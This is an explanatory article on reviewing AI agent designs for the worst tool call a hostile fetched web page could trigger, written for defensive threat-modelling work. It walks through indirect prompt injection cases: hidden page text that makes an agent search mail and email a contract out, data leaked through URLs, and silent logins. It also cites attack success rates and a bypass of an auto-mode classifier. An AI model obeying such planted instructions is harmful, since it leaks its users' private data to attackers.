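# Reviewing AI agent designs for the most damaging tool call a fetched web page could cause

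## What does the review ask, and what must a reader know about agents?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that runs it in a loop and carries out the tool calls the model writes. A tool call is a request with arguments, such as a request to fetch a particular page, search a particular mailbox, or send a particular text to an address. Companies sell agents that browse the web, read their users' mail and calendars, and act in their users' accounts. These agents constantly take in text written by strangers, some of whom may be hostile. Anyone who controls a web page can write an instruction to agents on it, and an agent that loads the page may carry out that instruction with its user's access.

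One form of security review addresses this danger in the agent's design. Reviewers take a description of the agent, including its tools and the data it can reach, and work out the worst tool call that could follow if the agent fetched a page written by an attacker. A useful answer gives the specific call and its arguments, such as an email to an outside address containing last month's invoices, and lists every step between the page and that call. Reviewers assume that once hostile text reaches the model, the model may make any call available to it. This premise is known as assumed compromise.

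### The agent loop

Nearly everything in the review depends on how an agent gets from a request to an action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent:

1. The user types a request. The software combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and the result is the prompt.
2. The software passes the prompt to the model as tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model produces new tokens, and these become text again.
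3. The output is either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call.
4. If it is a tool call, the software executes the call and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The software queries the model again with the longer prompt. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a call.

A model's context is all the text it has available when it chooses its next step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the conversation so far carries over into the user's next request. A page that the agent fetched early on is therefore still in the context many calls later, when the user may have moved on to something else. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answering one request. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a smaller list of items that represents what has happened. This is done to save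 space, and reviewers cannot count on it to remove a hostile sentence.

According to Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a tool's name and a set of arguments, and ordinary code runs the tool. This matters for security because that code can reject a call. For example, if the code that sends email limits who can receive it, that limit holds regardless of what the model has read.

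Where a tool runs also affects what the developer can inspect. The developer's own application runs some tools, and Anthropic's servers run others, including the one that fetches web pages. In a turn that uses only server-run tools, the servers normally feed the results back to the model before any response reaches the application. The developer can check a later call to an email tool that runs in the application, but has had no chance to inspect the page that prompted the call.

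Agents that operate a browser follow the same cycle with different tools. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes an agent that observes the state of a page, reasons about the next step, clicks or types, and then receives the page's new state. Its tools have names like "navigate" and "submit input". An agent with these tools can send an email if it can press buttons on a webmail site, even though none of the tools is named for email.

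### One stream of text

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a model receives system instructions, the user's request, retrieved pages and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream of tokens. A person reading a web page for an employer, by contrast, knows which words came from the employer and which from the page. Developers divide the model's stream with role tags, which label a stretch of text as coming from, for instance, the user or a tool. The roles carry different levels of authority, and a tag for tool output is supposed to mean that the model should use the content but never obey it.

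However, the tags are just more text in the same stream, and whether a model respects them depends on its training. Ye and his co-authors tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical passages inside different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the tag's effect on the model's internal state. When they then placed text in the style of a user's request inside tool output, the probes mostly classified it as user text despite the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Probing requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed commercial models, so the evidence for those is less direct.

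*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the stored-program computer, which keeps instructions and data in the same memory. The paper is adapted from a submission to the US standards agency NIST by Perplexity, a company that makes browsing agents. According to the paper, each generation of computing platforms has brought a new version of the problem, and agents have brought perhaps the most severe one, because plain text now acts as code by steering which tools the software runs.

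In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Parameterised queries stop this by fixing in advance which part of a query is command and which is data, so the database never runs input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that no such separation exists inside a language model, because the model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. David C, the technical director at the Centre who wrote it, thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection the way engineers cured SQL injection.

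### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early work assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that a third party can plant instructions in content that an application, such as an agent, is likely to retrieve while working for someone else, and so affect that person's session without direct access to it. They named this indirect prompt injection.

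In one demonstration, Greshake's group used the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page a user had open. Text hidden from the user still influenced the model. The group also found that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other software. This is worse for agent designers than a chatbot repeating a planted falsehood to one reader, because a planted call can have effects outside the conversation. The group compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

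Those experiments are old for this field. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that models have become less vulnerable to crude planted commands, and that attackers have responded with messages closer to social engineering, such as a plausible work email claiming that the assistant already has authorisation. The basic attack has not changed. Li and colleagues give the example of a poisoned page containing instructions for a browsing agent to read the user's Google Calendar and send the entries to the attacker's server.

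Whoever wrote that page has no access to the calendar, so the attack uses the agent's access. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so engineers had given it permission to write in its own directory, which also contained the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

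Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the engineers who installed it, but no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a given file. He also observed that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when someone added the permission. To notice the problem, the programmers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An agent that only summarises web pages can become wrong in the same way when someone connects it to a mailbox. Reviewers of an agent are likewise trying to examine every situation in which it uses its authority.

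Hardy's remedy was a scheme in which the compiler would hold a separate capability for each file, a reference that both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so that a user could hand over only authority the user already had. David C doubts that anything comparable can repair the model itself, which he calls "inherently confusable". He recommends reducing the likelihood and the impact of an attack. For a system with tools, he takes the impact to be the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. This is an upper limit, because code around the model may already refuse some of the calls. A reviewer has to look more closely at the design to find out which calls remain possible.

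### Source, sink, path and trust boundary

Reviewers borrow terms from ordinary software security to examine a design more closely. OpenAI describes using source-sink analysis for ChatGPT, reasoning that an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In an agent that fetches pages, a source is a point where text an attacker can write enters the agent's context. A sink is a tool call, with particular arguments, that can do harm. The path is the sequence of steps by which content from the source can cause or shape that call.

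Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and the agent can fetch pages, search the user's mailbox and send email.

1. The model writes a call to fetch the page, and the software downloads it.
2. The software appends the page's text to the context. Among the product descriptions is a paragraph, invisible in a browser, in which the attacker asks for the latest contract in the mailbox to go to an outside address.
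3. The model writes a call to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and appends the contract to the context.
4. The model writes a call to send an email, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the contract as the body. The software sends it.
5. The model writes the summary that the user wanted.

The source is step 2, where the agent takes in the page's text. The sink is the email in step 4, with that recipient and body. The definition of a sink includes the arguments because the same tool does no harm when it emails the finished summary to the user. The agent's builders meant it to be able to make every call in the list, and a user who looks only at the answer will see nothing wrong.

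A trust boundary is a line in the design where data passes between parties or components that are trusted differently. In the example, the page's text crosses one when it passes from a stranger's server into the context, and the model's request crosses another when it reaches the software that holds the user's mail credentials. The contract crosses a third when it goes out to the attacker. This movement of private data to an attacker is called exfiltration. Reviewers mark these boundaries because a crossing is the natural place for a check. In UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, the boundary lies at the model's context, where trusted instructions and untrusted data meet. A map of a real product needs more detail. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes dividing the Comet browser into two trust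 zones and working out which tools moved data between them before attacking it.

### A form of threat modelling

This kind of review is a form of threat modelling, an older practice that the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. Reviewers can start early because they work from a drawing or description of the system. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Quick Start Guide* recommends threat modelling for finding problems in a system "even before you've built it". For an agent, that may mean removing a tool from its list before any customer depends on it.

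Many practitioners organise the work around four questions, whose wording and history Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains:

- **"What are we working on?"** Reviewers of an agent answer with its tools, its inputs and the data it can reach, often as a diagram of how data flows between them.
- **"What can go wrong?"** Here the answer is the damaging call and the path that leads to it.
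- **"What are we going to do about it?"** Shostack lists mitigating, eliminating, accepting and transferring a risk. In the supplier example, taking away the email tool would eliminate that path, and restricting the permitted recipients would mitigate the risk.
- **"Did we do a good job?"** Reviewers check whether they understood the design and whether the fixes they asked for exist.

Shostack warns against rephrasing these questions, because the loose wording lets people give answers nobody planned for. The question about the fetched page deliberately narrows "What can go wrong?", which makes such answers less likely. Onofri (2025), in *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, applies the four questions to the same kind of product for the web standards body W3C and singles out three connections to the outside: the user's input, other agents or plugins, and the web. A review that starts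 from a hostile page covers the web, but a malicious plugin needs its own analysis.

Mudryi and colleagues observe that older threat models for AI have concentrated on attacks against the machine-learning model itself, such as poisoned training data. These threat models tend to leave out attacks through ordinary web content, which can lead to stolen credentials and unauthorised actions even when nobody has tampered with the model.

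Researchers also measure this danger, and their results are easy to mistake for a review. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 test cases, ran them against 30 agents, and recorded the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced what the attacker wanted. Attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 with ordinary prompting succeeded in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the attacker's text included a stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions. Against a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use, they succeeded in about 7%. These models are long out of date, and newer ones have to be tested separately because each figure applies only to one model facing one set of attacks.

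Reviewers can review a design without a model. If an agent can fetch any page, search a mailbox and email anyone, they can write down the path from a fetched page to an outgoing email as soon as someone proposes the design. That path exists even if only 7% of attacks succeed. Reviewers can't tell from the design how often attacks along that path would work, which a company may well want to know when deciding how urgently to act.

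Extra steps in an attack may add little protection, even though each gives the model another chance to stop. When Zhan's team tried to steal data from the prompted GPT-4 agent, the agent retrieved the private data in about 33% of cases, and in about 98% of those cases it then sent the data to the attacker.

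## Why assume that the model will obey a hostile page?

Reviewers assume that the model will obey a hostile page, even though the GPT-4 agents in the *InjecAgent* tests ignored most planted instructions and newer models ignore nearly all of them in some tests. Simon Willison, the independent developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025) that anyone who can get text into an agent's context "should be considered to have full control over what your agent does next". In *Building secure AI agents*, the software company Vercel applies this rule to design by asking what could happen if the model followed an attacker's text exactly. If the result would be intolerable, Vercel advises taking the capability away from the model.

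Current models usually do not obey a hostile page. The argument for designing agents as if they will is that models do not reliably separate instructions from data, attackers can adapt and retry, and one successful attack can be enough.

### Models do not reliably separate instructions from data

The experiments with role tags showed that a model can mistake a stranger's text for its user's. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measured this weakness across nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message did not make the models keep the two apart. Rewording the prompt, optimising it automatically and fine-tuning the model each failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and was still useful. Usefulness matters here because people do ask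 agents to follow instructions on a page, such as an installation guide.

Later work has tried to build the missing mechanism. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding whether it belongs to a command or to a document. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an architecture change that rotates the embeddings of data, so the same word is represented differently in each role. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its pretraining, and the altered models separated instructions from data better even without special safety training. But the model still has to learn what to do with the rotated embeddings, so it is less likely to mistake data for instructions but still can, whereas a parameterised database query rules that mistake out. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully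 solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Attackers can adapt and retry

An imperfect model may not be safe enough, because attackers can use attacks its developers did not prepare for. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist someone who has studied the product.

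Attackers can also try again. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces figures for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of indirect attacks. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, but an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, ten times as often. The previous version, Opus 4.8, did worse, at 0.5% and 5.5%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases. Developers do not always publish such figures. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's safety report on the earlier GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates change across repeated attempts.

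An attacker has to write a hostile page only once, and every agent that loads it gives the attacker another attempt, each against a different user's mailbox or files. A provider that watches traffic across many users may notice and block the page, but some of those attempts will already have happened.

### One success can be enough

In the supplier example, the attacker needs the agent to send only one email. Once the contract has reached an outside address, nobody can recall it, even if the agent behaved well on the previous thousand pages. Some other calls can be undone. If a hostile page makes an agent write a bad draft that stays in a folder, the user can delete it. The claim is therefore strongest for calls with irreversible effects, which are a large part of what a reviewer is looking for.

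Willison has made the same point about filters for years. In a 2023 webinar, he said that "99% is a failing grade" in application security because capable and motivated people will keep picking at a system until they find the 1% that gets through (Willison, 2023, *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*). Two years later, he said that if defences against SQL injection had worked only 99% of the time, criminals would have drained our bank accounts decades ago (Willison, 2025, *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*).

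Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when developers apply them correctly, and a developer who makes a mistake can correct it and be fully protected again. Willison uses this example to answer the common claim that no security measure works 100% of the time. Agents have no equivalent of the parameterised query inside the model, but a 99% filter is still useful because it stops most attackers who try once. An attacker who can keep trying, with an independent 1% chance each time, is more likely than not to succeed within 69 attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate from Anthropic's own testing and describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

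A filter of this kind is a probabilistic control, which means it works only some of the time. Model training and human approval are also probabilistic controls. A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary code enforces, such as a fixed list of permitted recipients, and it does not depend on a model's or a person's judgement. Under assumed compromise, the reviewer works out the worst case as if every probabilistic control had failed.

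### The best evidence that the model will not obey

Assuming that these defenses will fail looks harsh given results published in August 2026. Anthropic was making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its software-writing agent. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call in place of the user. Anthropic had found user approval to be a poor safeguard. Other software scans incoming web pages and tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to the context when it finds a likely attack.

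According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company commissioned an evaluation from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tested 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic and ran each one 10 times, which makes 720 attempts. A success meant an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as exfiltration of sensitive data or financial fraud. The results were:

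- **Claude in auto mode:** no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.
- **Claude without that safeguard:** an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.
- **GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with OpenAI's automatic reviewer:** 5.83% succeeded.
- **GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access and no reviewer:** 19.03% succeeded.

Anthropic paid for this test and published it to support a product decision, which is a reason for caution, although the firm did withhold the scenarios. A bigger reason is that the testers used attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the results. The attacks were not adapted to any of the models tested, and a determined attacker would adapt them.

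The test may also have made the products look worse than they are, because Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. Anthropic says the results are better read as a measure of the underlying model than of all the protections a real deployment might have. It also notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the figures for Codex.

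These results are weak evidence of how much auto mode itself contributed. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, an average of 0.09% means two successes in 2,160, and a drop from two to none could easily be luck. Most of the resistance seems to have come from the models. In a different test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were built to find the classifier's weak points and that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

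Other results point the same way as the 720 failures. Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* offers evidence from people with no stake in Anthropic's sales. Developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an agent and try to extract a secret it held. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, which was already old by the time of the Trajectory Labs test, and its prompt contained a short list of rules against obeying emails. The test covered only one agent and one secret, but the attackers were people who could try anything they could think of.

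In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) writes that he would love to believe Anthropic has solved the problem, but he wants more independent confirmation and prefers to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on the same product, tested in only 15 runs according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. Anthropic itself says in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

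### What can 720 failures establish?

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding and that no attempt affects another. The chance of no success in *n* attempts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/*n*.

With no successes in 720 attempts, the upper limit on the true success rate is 3/720, about 0.42%, or one in 240. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no successes would have been less than 5%.

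But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run 10 times each. A model that recognises a planted instruction on the first run will probably recognise it on the other nine. At the extreme, ten runs of a scenario are no more informative than one, so *n* is 72 and the upper limit rises from 3/720 (about 0.42%) to 3/72 (about 4.2%). If 4% of the attack ideas available to an attacker worked every time, a random selection of 72 ideas would miss all of the working ones about once in twenty tries. The appropriate limit for the real test is between 0.42% and 4.2%.

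Even at a true success rate of 0.1%, well below both limits, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A moderately popular web page could get that many agent visits in a short time.

This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and so overstates what an attacker gains from repetition alone. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* puts the attack success rate against an older model at 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have produced about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. One would expect this shortfall if some targets fail quickly and others resist however often the attacker tries.

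The same clustering makes large tests less thorough than they look. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes experiments from *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of how developers use automated attacks to train agents. One attack tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and another found 4,282. After the model was retrained on the larger collection, new attacks succeeded up to 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after retraining on the smaller one. Those rates come from only 40 tasks, which the team chose because they were known weak spots. The researchers attribute the result at least partly to the tools rewording the same few tricks, so thousands of attempts may contain only a few dozen different ideas.

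Whatever the value of *n*, the upper limit also applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the ones in the test, and an attacker can use others. Someone who finds a text that works half the time will put it on every page they control, which makes the average over all the texts that failed irrelevant.

### What have newer tests found?

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* partly provides the independent check that Willison wanted. It covers models released after the Trajectory Labs test, including Google's Gemini 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, planted attacks modelled on real incidents in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with an attack success rate of 2.4%. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% (±4.2 percentage points) for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.

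Opus 5 is the same model that withstood all 720 attempts in auto mode. PromptArmor tested models at medium effort, on different tasks and without Claude Code's safeguards, so its result does not contradict the earlier one. It does show that the rate in one test is a poor guide to the rate in another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks through the chat succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones.

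| Test of indirect attacks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, with automatic review of calls | 0% | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, without it | 0.09% (average for latest Claude models) | 19.03% |
| Benchmark quoted by Schneier, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI's own tests | no figure | 3.77% |

Opus 5 does better than GPT-5.6 Sol wherever the table has figures for both, so the tests are measuring something real. But Sol's figures differ by a factor of nearly nine from test to test. To estimate the probability that the model will obey a hostile page, a reviewer would have to decide which test most resembles the product under review, and there may be none that resembles it.

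### What the premise is for, and what it costs

Assumed compromise avoids that decision because it puts an upper bound on harm without requiring a forecast. Whatever a hostile page says, the damage cannot exceed what the available tool calls can do. In the supplier example, the worst case is that the contract leaves the company, whether this would happen on one hostile page in ten or one in a million. To estimate its expected losses, a company also needs test results and some idea of how many hostile pages its agents will encounter.

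The bound also still holds after a change of model, which matters when developers replace models every few months. Vercel gives the example of a tool that retrieves analytics for one of a company's customers. If the model fills in the customer's identifier as an argument, a hostile page could cause the agent to retrieve another customer's data. The developer can instead fix the identifier in code when creating the tool. Then no model, even one that obeys the hostile page, can use this tool to reach another customer's records.

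Applied strictly, this assumption can rule out ordinary requests. Willison quotes a design rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Suppose the user in the supplier example wants the agent to read a price on the supplier's page and email it to a colleague. The agent would be writing an email after reading untrusted text, so a strict reviewer has to object unless code restricts the recipient and the contents. Willison admitted in 2023 that developers would sometimes have to refuse to build what people wanted, which he called "a miserable thing to do".

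He has also described the drawbacks of such refusals. In his 2025 talk he said that a coding agent running without approval prompts felt like a completely different product. While he had breakfast, one got a new text-recognition model working on unfamiliar hardware in 40 minutes, with three further prompts from him. His compromise is to run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. He considers the network limits much harder to get right than the file limits. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but Anthropic sells the product, and the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

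Probabilistic controls can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Help Net Security describes a detection tool that discards any document it flags, including the information the agent needed from it. Under one attack, an agent protected by this tool completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Such controls don't always have this effect. A small model trained with the *PIPETTE* method completed slightly more tasks than the original when no attack was present, 64.95% against 61.86%.

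How much usefulness an agent loses under a strict review depends largely on which calls the reviewers count as damaging. An agent is useless for most research if it can't make any outside requests after reading its first page, but losing the ability to email strangers may not take away anything its user wanted.

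## How do reviewers list the damaging calls an agent could make?

To find the most damaging call, reviewers first make an inventory of every call the agent can make. They work from the agent's configuration, its code and the permissions on the accounts it uses. Product descriptions are little help because they cover what an agent is for and leave out most of what it could do.

### The tool inventory

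For each tool, reviewers write down:

1. its name and who supplied it
2. its arguments, and whether the model or the developer's code chooses each one
3. the credentials it runs with
4. what it can read, including private data and text that strangers can write
5. what it can change
6. whether anyone can undo the change

The agent in the supplier example has a short inventory:

| Tool | Arguments the model chooses | Credentials | Reads | Changes | Can anyone undo it? |
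|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page | The full web address | None | Any public page | Nothing, but the site's owner sees the address | No |
| Search the mailbox | Search terms | The user's mail account | All of the user's mail | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Send an email | Recipient, subject, body | The user's mail account | Nothing | Sends a message in the user's name | No |

The first row is the easiest to get wrong because fetching a page can send data as well as read it. The model chooses the whole address, so it could put a sentence from the contract into an address on the attacker's web server. The attacker would then find the sentence in the server's log.

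Reviewers also need to consider credentials, because an agent can misuse a password that the model has never seen. Mudryi and colleagues describe how Browser Use, an open-source browsing agent, keeps secrets out of the prompt by giving the model a placeholder for each one and swapping in the real value just before it executes a call. If the model types the placeholder into a form on the attacker's page, the software will enter the real password unless it first checks which site is open. Mudryi's team also found a way to bypass Browser Use's domain check.

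Some tools come with hints that help with the last two items. Many agents load their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four hints that a tool's supplier can attach: whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If there are no hints, the agent's software should assume the worst on all four. Reviewers can do the same for any tool they don't yet understand.

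Reviewers have to check what each tool does as well as read its hints, because a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. The hints also describe one tool at a time, but users routinely combine tools from several suppliers in a single session, so the inventory has to cover the whole session.

### Capabilities that appear in no tool list

An agent can have effects outside the conversation without calling a named tool. If the chat window displays images and the model's answer includes an image's web address, the user's device requests the image as soon as the answer appears. Whoever runs the image's server then receives the address, including any data the model wrote into it. Similarly, when an agent posts a link in a chat service, the service may fetch the linked page to build a preview, even if nobody clicks the link. Reviewers give each of these features its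 own row in the inventory, with the web address as the argument.

Saved memory needs two rows, one for writing and one for reading. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that stored a confidential financial forecast in its memory, retrieved it three days later in a new session, and copied the revenue figure into a report. An instruction from a hostile page can stay in memory between sessions in the same way. Writing to memory therefore counts as a change that outlasts the session, and reading from it counts as a source, even if the agent fetches no page that day.

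An agent's tools can include other agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a customer-service system whose first agent only sorts incoming questions and hands each one to a specialist. An inventory of the first agent's tools would list only these handoffs. But one specialist can start refunds, and a handoff passes along the latest state of the conversation, so hostile text that reaches the first agent can also reach the specialist that can start refunds. The inventory therefore has to include the tools of every agent that the first one can call, directly or through another agent.

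*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) adds two sinks that are easy to forget: the code that writes logs and the code that loads skills, which are packaged routines that extend what an agent can do. Writing a log entry may expose data if an outside company stores the logs.

### Why the entry is a call with arguments

A sink, or damaging call, is a tool call with particular arguments, so reviewers need more than an inventory of tools to list the sinks. For example, programmers push code many times a day, which means uploading changes to a shared repository. Pushing a confidential design document to a private repository is normal, but the same action would publish the document if the repository were public.

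The destination, branch, type and content of a push all affect whether it is damaging, and the tool's name shows none of them. According to Anthropic's configuration reference for auto mode, the classifier that checks Claude Code's calls accepts confidential material in a private repository, but never passwords or personal data from elsewhere. By default it allows a push to most branches of the repository in use. It separately judges a push to a branch with a name like "production" or "release", because that push might put the code into service. It blocks a force push, which can overwrite other people's work. It also blocks a code change that would send secrets outside the repository when an automated build runs it.

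Reviewers should look up the facts that these judgements depend on. For example, Anthropic's classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name, or other evidence the classifier can read, suggest otherwise. A program deciding in the middle of a task may need such a default, but a reviewer can check the repository's settings.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions caused an agent to read files in a private repository and publish their contents in a public one. The paper also gives an example with no attacker, in which a calendar agent can list events, update events and send email. When the user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, the agent correctly moves the meeting and emails the colleague to explain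 why. The agent uses the right tool and writes to the right person, but the body of the email discloses the user's treatment.

Writing out the arguments also shows reviewers which details they have left out. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 write attacker instructions for their benchmark, about 30% lacked a detail that the tool required. One told the agent to sell 50 units of the user's Bitcoin but didn't name a currency, so the agent would have had to stop and ask. The researchers fixed it by adding "for USD", and an attacker could do the same. A missing argument therefore usually means the reviewer's entry is unfinished, not that the agent is safe. But if the tool requires something an outsider can't know, such as an internal account number, the reviewer has to find an earlier call that the attack could use to read it.

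### Trail of Bits' map of a browsing agent

A browsing agent may have only a handful of tools but can use them on any website, which makes it hard to list calls one by one. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, sorts them by where they move data. It divides the system into four trust zones:

- **Chat context:** the parts of the agent on the user's side, including the agent loop and the conversation history.
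- **Third-party servers:** the parts that run elsewhere, mainly the model itself when another company provides it. Data sent there is out of the user's control.
- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user deals with, each of which is a separate zone holding its own private data. Browsers normally keep them apart with the same-origin policy, a rule that stops a script on one site from reading data on another.
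- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including the attacker's sites and documents.

Each tool moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits names four classes of movement that can violate the boundaries:

| Class | From | To | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network | Chat context | Fetching a web page, attaching a PDF |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Browsing origins | Chat context, and on to third-party servers if another company runs the model | Reading the user's account on a website, including excerpts of browsing history |
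| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Chat context | Browsing origins | Logging the user in, adding to the browsing history |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Chat context | External network | Any web request, including one caused indirectly by operating a page |

Trail of Bits attacked several browsing agents and found that different combinations of these classes produced different harms. The vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so Trail of Bits did not name the products, and outsiders can't tell how widely each attack would work.

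INJECTION alone was enough to produce false answers. The testers put a made-up story in a shared text snippet, and an agent that read it claimed Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The snippet also told the agent to answer any request for a summary with a sentence about butterflies, so a user who asked what the document contained would have noticed nothing. The agent needs no damaging tool for this, since the harm comes from what the user does with the answer.

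Combining an INJECTION tool with a CTX_OUT tool leaked chat content. The planted text asked the agent to add the user's name to the end of a web address on the attacker's site and then open that address. A tool that fetches any page belongs to both classes, because it brings in strangers' text and sends out an address. An attacker can therefore carry out the whole attack through one tool that many developers would consider harmless.

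With CTX_IN as well, the attacker could steal data from other sites. The planted text told the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, find the name in the greeting, and load an address containing it. This worked because the agents reused the user's cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a logged-in visitor. In a variant that needed no account page, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalised results, and sent it to the attacker.

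The silent login combined INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN. A hostile page contained a link that logs anyone who opens it into the attacker's account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link. The user might then type private information into the account, believing it was their own. No private data leaves during the attack, so reviewers who look only for exfiltration would miss it. The same two classes let an attacker fill a user's browsing history with illegal sites.

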